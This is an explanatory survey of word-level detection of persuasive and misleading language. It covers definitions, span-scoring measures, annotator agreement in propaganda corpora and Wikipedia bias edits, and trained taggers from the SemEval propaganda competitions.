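# Detecting Persuasive and Misleading Words in Text Written by Language Models

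## What word-level detection is and how it is scored

Word-level detection is the task of marking the words or phrases in a text that have some property, such as being persuasive or misleading. A document-level classifier gives a whole article one label, whereas a word-level detector highlights stretches of it and often labels each with a persuasion technique, such as "loaded language" (words with strong emotional force, used to sway the reader) or "appeal to fear". Researchers call a highlighted stretch a span, and it can run from one word to several sentences. The task is also called token-level detection because language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

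Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave the task much of its present form in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*. Earlier studies had often labelled every article from a propagandistic outlet as propaganda, although such outlets also print neutral reports and respectable ones sometimes push an agenda. The team had six professional annotators mark the spans of text that used any of eighteen propaganda techniques in 451 news articles. The team argued that a highlighted phrase can show a reader why a system judged an article to be propaganda. Researchers have since applied the same idea to text that language models write.

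### Persuasive, manipulative, misleading and false

People often expect a detector to find four properties at once, and the four do not always occur together.

Persuasiveness is the broadest concept. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) defines persuasive language as a style of writing that aims to influence the reader through rhetorical devices. The attempt need not succeed, and the reasoning behind it may be sound or unsound. "Get the flu vaccine this autumn. It lowers your risk of serious illness but does not eliminate it" is persuasive in this sense, and also true and fair.

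Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) calls a language model's output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe or do, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. It treats deception as the special case that instils a false belief, so a text can manipulate without deceiving. For example, "If you loved your children you would sign tonight, before you talk yourself out of it" makes no checkable factual claim and works through guilt and time pressure. A later paper from the same group, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), adds that the influence must deliberately bypass reasoning. This makes the annotator's job harder, because a phrase seldom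 reveals intentions and, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out, manipulation often works by hiding them.

Some authors use "persuasion" only for appeals to reason and evidence, while most of the work on AI uses it to include manipulation. The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is also blurry. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same conversation. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives an example more relevant to text, in which a writer who supports an argument with selected facts may be using either rational persuasion or manipulation.

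A misleading text tends to leave the reader with a false belief. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, regardless of whether the individual statements are true. Suppose a shop's sales rose every month for three years before a new manager arrived, and kept rising every month afterwards. The sentence "Sales have risen every month since the new manager arrived" is true and contains no emotive words, but a reader will still credit the manager.

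Falsity is the simplest of the four properties. "The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea" is false, and a reader who believes it is misled, so false and misleading text overlap. But the sentence doesn't urge anyone to do anything, and it has no persuasive wording for a detector to mark.

Whether a message misleads is only loosely related to whether it is fabricated, emotional or persuasive. Yi collected 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated; a language model proposed labels and people checked them. Of the 2,052 messages with an identified way of misleading, only 330 relied on fabricated or altered content. The most common mechanism was an inference that the evidence did not support. Emotional intensity was high in 58.3% of the misleading messages and low in 13.7%, but its statistical association with misleadingness was small. Only 63 messages did not mislead, and three quarters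 of them were persuasive.

In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) had five language models look for six broad persuasion strategies in news articles and social media posts of known credibility. On average, the models found at least one strategy in 92% of the disinformation and 72% of the credible texts, so treating any persuasion as a sign of disinformation would wrongly flag most credible texts. The models' labels will contain errors, but the high rate in credible texts is unsurprising because one of the strategies covers appeals to authority, and credible reporting often quotes experts.

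The four properties also differ in where the evidence for them is found. An annotator can identify emotive wording from the text alone, but would need outside sources to check the shop's earlier sales. For the 2019 corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues chose only techniques that an annotator could judge without such sources, so they left out card stacking, the selective presentation of evidence. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 23 techniques for Arabic and English that also omits card stacking. A detector trained on these datasets therefore gets no labelled spans that mislead in the way the sales sentence does.

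### Machine authorship is a separate question

Word-level detection of persuasion concerns whether a text's wording persuades or misleads, regardless of who or what wrote it. Determining whether a machine wrote the text is a separate task.

It is now easier to establish whether a model wrote a text than whether the text is honest. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully machine-written texts, as many as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents. Knowing whether a model wrote a text tells us little about its honesty, since the same model can write a hospital leaflet and a fraudulent advertisement.

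*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a classifier can detect false text from its style. The classifier could spot a single machine-written sentence inside a human-written article with high accuracy, but it reached only 71% when separating true machine-written answers from false ones. When the researchers added or removed two negations in human-written articles, it reached 53%, close to guessing. The paper's explanation is that people's style shifts when they lie, while a language model writes in the same style whether its text is true or false. The models tested are long out of date, but the explanation does not depend on their being weak.

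Human readers show a similar split. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants who read truthful machine-written text identified its origin 44.6% of the time, which is below chance, but judged its truthfulness correctly 65.8% of the time. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) found in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that research on machine-text detection has no common understanding of which uses of machine-written text are harmful.

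### Kinds of detector

Word lists mark or count terms from a fixed dictionary of emotional or persuasive words. Trained taggers are language models, usually small ones such as Google's BERT, that researchers fine-tune (train further) on spans marked by people to label each token. Prompted language models are general-purpose systems that receive instructions and definitions and write out the spans they find. Internal scores are numbers that researchers read for each token from a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text.

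Researchers mainly use word lists to compare groups of texts. For example, *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (2025) reports that false narratives about COVID-19 used emotional and persuasive words more often than factual content. This difference in averages does not show whether any one of those words misled anybody.

Prompted models have to report the position of a span by writing more text, which can introduce errors. Kmainasi and colleagues tried two formats. In one, the model copies the sentence with tags around each span, but it sometimes alters the sentence while copying. In the other, it lists quotations with their labels, but a quotation sometimes fails to match the original. The scoring program discards any span it cannot locate, so a prompted model can pick the right phrase and still lose credit because it copied the text incorrectly.

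### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of what a detector flags that is correct. Recall is the share of what it should flag that it finds. If annotators have marked twelve words, and a detector flags ten, six of them correctly, then precision is 6/10 = 0.60 and recall is 6/12 = 0.50. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 0.55. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector that flags very little or flags everything cannot get a high F1, though it can still get a middling one. In the 2019 propaganda corpus, about 24% of the test sentences contained a propaganda technique, and a rule that flagged every sentence scored an F1 of 0.39.

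A detector can be scored on tokens or on whole spans. Token-level F1 treats each token as right or wrong and gives span boundaries no special role. Measures that count whole spans need a rule for predictions that are in the right place but have the wrong boundaries. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) describes two simple rules. Exact match accepts a span only if both boundaries match the annotator's, while binary overlap accepts any span that shares at least one token with an annotated span.

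Neither rule suits persuasion techniques well, because their spans vary so much in length. In the 2019 corpus, loaded language averaged 24 characters and appeals to authority 131. Da San Martino and colleagues therefore adapted a measure from plagiarism detection that gives partial credit by the character, here called overlap-adjusted F1. If S is the set of spans the detector marks and T the set of reference spans, then

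precision = (1/|S|) × Σ |s ∩ t| / |s|

recall = (1/|T|) × Σ |s ∩ t| / |t|

where |S| and |T| are the numbers of spans in the two sets, |s| and |t| are the lengths of single spans, |s ∩ t| is the number of characters that a marked span s shares with a reference span t, and the sums run over all pairs. Precision is thus the average fraction of each marked span that lies inside a reference span, and recall the average fraction of each reference span that the detector covers. In the version that also requires the name of the technique, a pair with different labels contributes nothing.

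Partial credit makes a large difference to the scores of real systems. *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) describes a trained tagger that missed a third of the reference spans entirely and found most of the others only in part. Exact-match scoring would have counted all these partial finds as failures. The tagger repeatedly joined two spans across the word "and".

### A worked example

Suppose an annotator has marked "disastrous plan" (15 characters, including the space) as loaded language, and a detector marks only "disastrous" (10 characters). The detector's span lies entirely inside the reference span, so overlap precision is 10/10 = 1. It covers 10 of the 15 reference characters, so recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. If each word counts as one token instead, precision is still 1, but recall is 1/2 and token-level F1 is 0.67.

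If the detector also wrongly flags one word elsewhere in the text, overlap precision becomes the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.50, and overlap F1 drops to 0.57. Token-level precision is also 0.50, and token-level F1 drops to 0.50.

| Measure | Marks "disastrous" only | Also flags one wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match F1 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary overlap F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Token-level F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
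| Overlap-adjusted F1 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Overlap-adjusted F1, label required and wrong | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the case where the detector calls the phrase "name calling" and the measure demands the right technique.

The measures also penalize different mistakes. Overlap-adjusted precision gives every marked span equal weight, whatever its length. If the wrongly flagged span were a twenty-word sentence instead of one word, overlap-adjusted F1 would stay at 0.57, while token-level F1 would fall to 0.09. Token-level scores also depend on how a model splits words into tokens. If it split "disastrous" into two tokens, the detector in the first column would have found two tokens out of three, and its score would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 even though it marked the same text.

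The formula needs checking because published versions differ. The 2019 paper and Kmainasi and colleagues give the divisors |s| and |t| in the order used above. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020), the report on a propaganda detection competition, reverses them, which would turn the 0.57 into 0.50.

### Comparing published scores

Scores depend heavily on the task. On the same test articles, one network from the 2019 paper scored an F1 of 0.61 for deciding which sentences contained a technique, 0.39 for locating the spans, and 0.23 for locating the spans and naming the technique. The flag-everything rule also scored 0.39 on sentences, but that isn't comparable to the network's 0.39 because one score is calculated over sentences and the other over spans.

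The 2020 competition had two parts, and their scores are also not comparable with each other. In one, systems had to find spans without naming the technique. In the other, they received the spans and had to choose among fourteen techniques. The organisers scored this second part by micro-F1, which pools all cases before calculating. With one label per case, micro-F1 equals accuracy, the share of correct answers. Pooling also lets common techniques dominate the score, and loaded language alone made up about a third of the marked instances in the 2019 corpus. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each class, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. A detector that handles only loaded language well can therefore have a respectable micro-F1 but a poor macro-F1.

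On a single dataset, the choice between measures may matter less. *Transformers* (2021) notes that the competition's span measure generally correlates with token-level F1, so a system that scores higher on one will often score higher on the other. Scores from different datasets don't reliably show which system is better, because the lists of techniques differ, annotators disagree about which words to mark, and precision falls when the target is rare. Differences in rarity can distort comparisons even within one study. Modzelewski and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.85 for recognising disinformation in texts where their models had found persuasion, and 0.39 where they had found none. Part of that gap is probably due to disinformation making up a smaller share of the second group.

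For these reasons, Kmainasi and colleagues decline to compare their results directly with those of two earlier competitions, one of which scored spans without labels and the other whole paragraphs. Elsewhere in this field, too, scores from different datasets or measures cannot be ranked against each other, so an F1 of 0.60 in one paper may reflect a weaker detector than 0.40 in another.

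## How people mark persuasive and biased words

Researchers train word-level detectors on words that people have marked, then test them on other text marked the same way. The labels come mainly from trained annotators, who mark persuasion techniques in articles, and from Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who remove words they find biased. People disagree a great deal in both settings, which affects what a detector can learn and what its scores mean.

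### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

The 451 articles that Da San Martino and colleagues annotated are now known as the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. They come from 13 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated as propagandistic and 36 that it did not. The propagandistic outlets supplied 372 of the articles, and three of those outlets (Freedom Outpost, Frontpage Magazine and shtfplan.com) supplied 244. A detector trained on the corpus therefore learns largely from the style of a few American political websites.

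The team decided against using crowdworkers because, in preliminary experiments, the average annotator was unlikely to label even clear propaganda as such if it matched their own beliefs. The eighteen definitions also take a long time to learn. The team instead hired a professional annotation company and gave its staff the definitions, examples and a flowchart of questions that begins by separating faulty reasoning from appeals to emotion.

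In a trial, four annotators independently marked six articles. They agreed so little that the team added a second stage. Two pairs of annotators then took about 220 articles each. Both members of a pair first marked every article alone. In the second stage, they met with a third person, the consolidator, to discuss all the spans and agree on a final version. The work took 395 hours, a little under an hour per article.

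The final version contains 7,485 spans, about 17 per article. Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of them. The corpus has only 15 examples of the straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view) and 17 of the bandwagon appeal ("everyone else is doing it"). These are too few to train or test a detector on, and the organisers of the 2020 competition merged several of the rarest techniques.

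### Kappa and gamma

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two people give the same answer, but it flatters them when most cases are negative. Suppose two people each flag 10 of 100 sentences as loaded, and five of those sentences are the same. They agree on 90 sentences, because both left 85 unflagged. Two people who each flagged ten sentences at random would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

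kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two values mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha, which also works for more than two annotators and for ordered scales.

Kappa needs a fixed list of items that everyone labels, such as sentences. Spans don't come as a list, because each annotator decides where they begin and end. Gamma deals with this by first matching up the spans of the two annotators in the way that fits best, leaving a span unmatched if nothing suits it. In its usual form, an unmatched span costs 1, and a matched pair costs

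((distance between the starts + distance between the ends) / sum of the two lengths)²

The total cost, divided by the average number of spans per annotator, is called the observed disorder. A program then places spans at random many times to estimate the disorder that chance would produce, and

gamma = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

In the sentence "The council's reckless scheme will bleed families dry", Anna might mark "reckless" (8 characters) and "bleed families dry", while Ben marks "reckless scheme" (15 characters) and "bleed families dry". Their first spans start together and end 7 characters apart, so the pair's dissimilarity is (7/23)² = 0.09. The second spans are identical, so their dissimilarity is 0, and the observed disorder is 0.09/2, or about 0.05. If the expected disorder were 1.8, gamma would be 0.97.

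Now suppose Ben overlooks "bleed families dry". The unmatched span adds a penalty of 1, so the disorder rises to 1.09/1.5 = 0.73, and gamma falls to 0.60 if the expected disorder stays the same. A missed span therefore lowers gamma much more than a disagreement over boundaries does. When annotators also name the technique used in each span, a matched pair with different names adds a further penalty.

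### Agreement on news articles

In the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, agreement (gamma) within the two pairs of annotators was 0.30 and 0.34 for spans alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. Da San Martino and colleagues report much higher values after the discussion stage, from 0.42 to 0.76 for spans alone and from 0.39 to 0.74 with techniques.

The higher values compare each annotator's work with the final version, which that annotator helped to write. The final version takes spans from both members of a pair, so each member's annotations will usually resemble it more than they resemble the other member's. The higher values are therefore not evidence that people came to agree with each other.

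Agreement was low mostly because annotators missed spans. Requiring them to choose the same technique as well lowered gamma by only 0.06, so they seldom gave different names to the same words. In the first stage, only one annotator in a pair marked 11,122 of the spans, and the annotators kept 5,921 of these (53%) after discussion. The share kept ranged from 31% for one annotator to 70% for another. The 5,921 spans would make up about four fifths of the final corpus, if the two counts are comparable. A single trained reader therefore misses many spans that the group accepts and marks many that it rejects, so some of a detector's false alarms on this corpus will be words that a professional annotator also marked.

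Kmainasi and colleagues followed a similar procedure for their newer Arabic and English collection. Three people annotated each Arabic paragraph and two expert consolidators reviewed the result, while each English article had at least two annotators and one expert. The reported gammas of 0.546 and 0.535 measure agreement between individual annotations and the final labels, so they are comparable to the 0.42 to 0.76 reported for the older corpus. They don't show that annotators now agree with each other more than the earlier pairs did, at 0.30 and 0.34.

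In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) had nine annotators with different ideological stances mark 20 techniques in 1,266 news articles about two major political events in India. The annotators trained in rounds, comparing their labels and refining the guidelines after each one. Their final agreement was an average F1 of 0.63 over all pairs of annotators. For each pair, F1 was computed by treating one person's spans as predictions and the other's as the reference, with overlap measured as the longest run of text that two spans share.

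| Dataset | What is compared | Measure | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Two annotators working alone | Gamma | 0.30 and 0.34 |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Each annotator with the final labels | Gamma | 0.42 to 0.76 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues, Arabic | Individual annotations with the final labels | Gamma | 0.546 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues, English | Individual annotations with the final labels | Gamma | 0.535 |
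| Afroz and colleagues | Pairs of annotators | Overlap F1 | 0.63 |

The last row is on a different scale from the others. When Ben overlooks a phrase, he and Anna have a gamma of 0.60 but an overlap F1 of just over 0.5. The 0.63 also comes from only 20 articles with 46 spans. The team chose these articles to include ambiguous cases, so agreement on ordinary articles could be higher.

The Indian annotators marked about 3 spans per article, compared with 17 in the older corpus. Longer articles or cruder propaganda in the older corpus could explain part of that gap. The list of techniques also affects what people mark. Loaded language makes up 34% of the spans in the older corpus and 9% in the Indian one, whose list also includes "smears" and a broader appeal to emotion. Detectors trained on the two datasets could therefore flag rather different text as "loaded language".

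### Labels from Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view, which includes not stating opinions as facts and preferring nonjudgmental language. Editors who fix a breach of this rule often say so in a comment, and the site keeps every earlier version of an article. *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) used this record to get labels without paying annotators. It searched articles with a history of neutrality disputes for short edits whose comments mentioned the rule. It found 2,235 sentences in which the editor had changed exactly one word, and it labeled that word as biased.

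The edits correct two kinds of bias. Framing bias comes from one-sided or subjective words, as when a writer calls large houses "McMansions". Epistemological bias comes from words that make a statement seem more or less believable than it should. For example, "claimed" casts doubt on a statement, while "revealed" presupposes that it is true. In a sample of 100 edits, 57 involved framing bias and 43 involved epistemological bias.

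Words like "revealed" can mislead, but they carry little emotion, so a detector built to find emotive language could easily miss them. Whether "revealed" is biased also depends on the facts, since the word is fine if everyone accepts that the statement it introduces is true.

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) did the same on a much larger scale in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*. They searched 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 and collected about 180,000 pairs of sentences from before and after an edit. In about 55,000 of these pairs, the editor had changed a single word.

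Both teams asked people and models to pick the one word that an editor had changed when correcting a sentence.

| Who or what picks the word | 2013 test | 2019 test |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | not reported |
| Crowdworkers, individually | 30% | not reported separately |
| Crowdworkers, overall result | 37% (most popular of ten answers) | 54% |
| Model from 2013, using word lists and grammar | 34% | 62% |
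| Fine-tuned BERT detector | not available | 76% |

The two columns use different sentences, and the 2013 model was trained on about 50,000 examples for the later test, up from fewer than 2,000 for the earlier one. But within the 2019 column, the detector clearly beat the crowdworkers. It had been trained on tens of thousands of editors' decisions, while crowdworkers in such tests have a definition and a few examples. Experience seems to matter for people too. Pryzant and colleagues found that editors with less than a month on the site made 15% of the neutralizing edits, compared with 34% of all edits.

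The 2013 crowdworkers chose the same word as each other 41% of the time, but the same word as the editor only 30%. In a sentence saying that some Christians "eschew orthodox theology", the workers and the model both picked "eschew", while the editor had replaced "orthodox". The workers apparently shared an idea of what bias sounds like that differed from the one editors apply when they know the topic.

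Labels taken from edits also have weaknesses. Each one records a single editor's decision. The method treats every word the editor left alone as neutral, though the editor may not have noticed it. About 6% of the edits in a hand-checked sample had nothing to do with bias; one, for example, corrected the name of a battle. Finding the edited word is also easier than real detection, because each sentence is known to contain exactly one word to find.

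### Language models and the neutrality rules

General-purpose language models learn Wikipedia's rules in training, and a user can also paste the rules into the prompt. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough to detect bias. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium to label sentences from the 2019 collection as biased or neutral. Half the sentences were from before the edit and half from after it. The models were right 58% of the time on average and 64% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the full text of the policy, or ten examples of editors' decisions, did not significantly change any model's accuracy.

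The models made different kinds of errors. GPT-3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased when it had no examples, while Mistral-Medium leaned towards "neutral". All of them relied heavily on strongly subjective words. For example, they flagged a sentence as biased because it reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, although the writer was only describing the advertisement.

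The team also asked GPT-4 to rewrite biased sentences and compared the words it removed with the words the editors had removed. GPT-4's recall was 0.79 and its precision was 0.37. It added or removed about 14 words per sentence, while the editors added or removed fewer than 4. When the team instructed it to change only what was necessary and gave no further steps, precision rose to 0.47 and recall fell to 0.67.

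Part of the low precision comes from treating the editor's version as the correct answer. GPT-4 removed the word "gimmick" from one sentence where the editor had kept it, and Ashkinaze and colleagues thought the model had arguably followed the policy better. Paid readers who didn't know which version was which chose the model's rewrite as more neutral about 70% of the time. Older neutralizing systems were also marked wrong for acceptable neutral rewrites that differed from the editor's, which made up roughly two fifths of a sample of 50 of their errors.

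These models date from early 2024, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what current models can do. However, models still disagree about which text is neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several language models rate whole articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, and Claude 25%. The models rarely gave ratings in opposite directions, which suggests that they differ mostly in how much slant they tolerate. The study did not compare the ratings with editors' changes, so it can't show which model is closest to Wikipedia's own standard. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on editors' decisions as a good fit for assessing the tone of Wikipedia articles.

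### Comparing two texts

People find it easier to say which of two texts is more persuasive than to name the technique in either, so Pauli and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of texts. A language model rewrote each of 2,697 short texts from news, debates and conversations to be more or less persuasive. Three annotators then chose the more persuasive text in each pair and said whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more so. They could not choose a tie, because the team wanted their intuition even when the difference was tiny.

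Annotators agreed well for such a subjective question (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61). But the team had people redo any batch that failed attention checks or had a kappa between annotators of 0.2 or below. These batches held 15.9% of the annotations. Removing careless work is reasonable, but requiring agreement also removes some honest disagreement, so the alpha is probably higher than it would be without that requirement.

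A comparison can show that a rewrite is more persuasive than the original, but not which words made the difference. An average score near zero is also ambiguous, since the texts may be equally persuasive or the annotators may have disagreed about which is more persuasive. The method is therefore better suited to measuring how persuasive a model's writing is than to training a detector that highlights words.

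### When a language model proposes the spans

Missed spans cause a lot of disagreement, so an obvious remedy is to have a language model propose spans and ask people to check them. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) compared annotation with and without the model's suggestions, using tweets about Russia's war in Ukraine that earlier annotators had identified as propaganda.

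In the first round, three people read 355 tweets and chose the most important of 14 techniques for each. Alpha was 0.12, and all three agreed on fewer than 8% of the tweets. In the second round, annotators also saw spans that Llama 3.3 had extracted, each with a suggested technique. Alpha rose to 0.59, all three agreed on 48% of the tweets, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds.

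This may be because the suggestions drew attention to phrases that people would otherwise have overlooked, or because people copied the model, an effect called anchoring. The team tried to limit anchoring by hiding the technique the model had chosen for the whole tweet. Even so, the annotators' majority choice agreed closely with the model's hidden choice, with a kappa of 0.84.

In tweets with at least three extracted spans, the first span's technique matched the hidden label 77% of the time, so an annotator could usually have arrived at that label by copying the first suggested technique.

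The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from anchoring, because the second round used different tweets and replaced the most experienced annotator with a new one, and the others had gained practice by then. No group saw deliberately wrong suggestions, so the experiment didn't test how readily people follow them. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that annotators may rely too much on the model. The annotators also never checked the spans. They could choose a different technique for the tweet, but they could not move a boundary or add a phrase that the model had missed.

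Until someone separates the two effects, high agreement on model-assisted labels is weak evidence that the labels are right. The risk is greatest in test data, because if annotators have adopted one model's tendencies, a detector with similar tendencies will score well even where it and the annotators are wrong. A team could reduce this risk by using assisted labels for training and having people mark the test set without a model's help.

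### Whether low agreement limits accuracy

Many researchers treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling for accuracy, because they don't expect a machine to agree with people more than people agree with each other. If they were right, the task would look hopeless at a gamma of 0.30.

A detector can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each annotator labels a sentence correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. For a yes-or-no label, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A perfect detector would match either annotator 80% of the time. Errors in the labels still limit the measured score, but the limit is higher if the detector is compared with final labels that have had some errors removed through discussion.

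A detector that learns from such flawed labels can also agree with the annotators more than they agree with each other. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who followed the same rule but applied it with a lot of randomness. A simple model learned from 1,000 labels, half from each annotator. On new cases, the annotators had an F1 of 0.58 with each other, and the model averaged 0.67 with them. Because the annotators' errors were random, the model learned the underlying rule and applied it consistently.

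The result held in many variants, including some in which the annotators had different thresholds. It failed when the annotators relied heavily on information that the model did not have. This may be the case for a tagger that reads one sentence at a time when the annotators read the whole article. Richie and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.48 between agreement and model performance, so low agreement is a reason to expect lower scores, though it does not set a fixed limit on them.

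The Wikipedia puzzle offers some evidence. The trained detector matched editors 76% of the time, while crowdworkers matched them only 54% of the time, so a detector can do better than untrained people. This does not fully test the claim, because the study does not report how often two experienced editors would have changed the same word.

High agreement among annotators can also be misleading. If they all overlook "revealed", they will agree perfectly about it, and a detector trained on their labels will miss it too.

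### One agreed answer or several

Most of these datasets keep a single final answer for each text. The best argument for this practice comes from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, whose annotators disagreed mostly because one of them had missed a phrase. Annotators can fix such oversights through discussion, and keeping both versions as if they were two opinions would only add noise.

Other disagreements are real differences of opinion. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers usually wrongly assume one true answer, when people may differ because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. This happens often with persuasive wording. One of the Wikipedia edits from the 2013 study replaced "pro-life" with "anti-abortion", and readers on opposite sides of that debate may disagree about which term is loaded. A consolidator has to choose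 one answer, and the published label then doesn't show that anyone disagreed. The crowdworkers who could not see propaganda in texts they agreed with are a harder case, because their answers may be biased but still reflect how many readers would react.

How to treat a disagreement therefore depends on why people disagreed, which the final labels don't show. An annotator who didn't mark "bleed families dry" may have overlooked it and will accept it once a colleague points it out, or may still think the phrase is fair comment after discussing it. Discussion stages already bring out this difference, and teams could record it with little extra work by publishing each person's marks before and after the discussion. Researchers could then train a detector on the agreed spans and have it estimate what share of readers would mark the contested ones. Two annotators per article are too few for such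 estimates, because the only possible shares are none, half and all.

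## Trained taggers, from news articles to Ukrainian Telegram posts

Trained taggers are fine-tuned models that label each token. In competitions, teams used them to find propaganda in English news articles in 2020 and manipulative passages in Ukrainian and Russian Telegram posts in 2025. The best 2025 system had an F1 of 0.64 for finding spans, while marking every character of every post would have scored 0.39.

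### How a tagger labels a sentence

Datasets usually store an annotated span as its start and end character positions, so the spans first have to become token labels. *Team DoNotDistribute at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) labelled a token as propaganda if any of its characters fell inside a span. This slightly limits the score a tagger can reach, because it labels whole tokens and some spans start or end in the middle of one.

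Many taggers use three labels. B marks the token that begins a span, I marks each further token inside it, and O marks everything outside. If each word is one token, the sentence from the previous section gets these labels when "reckless" and "bleed families dry" are the marked spans:

| The | council's | reckless | scheme | will | bleed | families | dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | B | O | O | B | I | I |

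The B label lets a tagger separate two spans that touch, and may also help it find whole phrases. *newsSweeper at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) reports higher scores with these three labels than with yes-or-no labels, and still higher scores with a fourth label for the end of a span. The predicted spans averaged 33 characters with yes-or-no labels and 36 with four labels, closer to the true average of 38.

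The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, and each layer of the model then mixes in information from the tokens around it. As a result, "bleed" ends up with a different vector in "bleed families dry" than in "the wound may bleed". A small final layer converts each vector into one score per label. During training, a program compares these scores with the annotators' labels and adjusts the model so that those labels score higher.

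If the tagger simply picks the best label for each token, the labels may not fit together. Suppose the end of the sentence gets these scores:

| Label | bleed | families | dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| O | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best label for each word gives O, I, I, which is a span without a beginning. Some taggers avoid this with a conditional random field (CRF), an extra layer that scores the whole sequence:

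sequence score = sum of the label scores + sum of the transition scores

A transition score measures how well one label follows another. The label I never comes straight after O in the training data, so the CRF learns a strongly negative score for that pair, say −10. If all other transitions score 0, the sequence O, I, I scores 6.0 − 10 = −4.0 and B, I, I scores 5.8, so the CRF chooses B, I, I.

A CRF helps only a little. In *aschern at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), adding one raised the F1 for finding spans from 0.478 to 0.488. Combining the taggers with and without the CRF raised it to 0.496, and cleaning up punctuation at the edges of spans raised it to 0.499. *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11* also reports a gain from a CRF, but the gain disappeared once self-training was added, in which a tagger labels new text and then learns from its own labels.

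A tagger with yes-or-no labels doesn't need a CRF, but it needs a threshold, the probability above which it flags a token. Suppose it gives "reckless" a probability of 0.9, "scheme" 0.4, "bleed" 0.7, "families" 0.45 and "dry" 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags "reckless", "bleed" and "dry", but misses "scheme" and the word in the middle of "bleed families dry". With a threshold of 0.35, it flags both "reckless scheme" and "bleed families dry" in full.

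Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Competitors typically try many thresholds on posts or articles they held back from training, and keep the one with the highest F1. A newsroom that wanted few false alarms would choose a higher threshold, so the published F1 would not describe its detector.

### News articles in 2020

Da San Martino and colleagues ran the SemEval-2020 Task 11 competition on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus and 90 new test articles. A 2019 competition had asked systems to find spans and name their techniques together, and the best F1 was only 0.25. The organisers therefore made these two separate tasks, with the spans already given in the second. Forty-four teams submitted results on the test articles.

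A team from Hitachi was best at finding spans, with an F1 of 0.52, a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.48. A baseline that placed spans at random had an F1 of 0.003. Hitachi's system combined taggers built on several language models, and used B, I and O labels with a CRF. The taggers were also trained on two auxiliary tasks, classifying the technique at each token and detecting sentences that contain propaganda.

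Different systems missed different spans. When the organisers marked every character that any of the top three systems had flagged, the result beat Hitachi's. Keeping only the characters that both of the top two had flagged raised precision to 0.67 but missed many spans.

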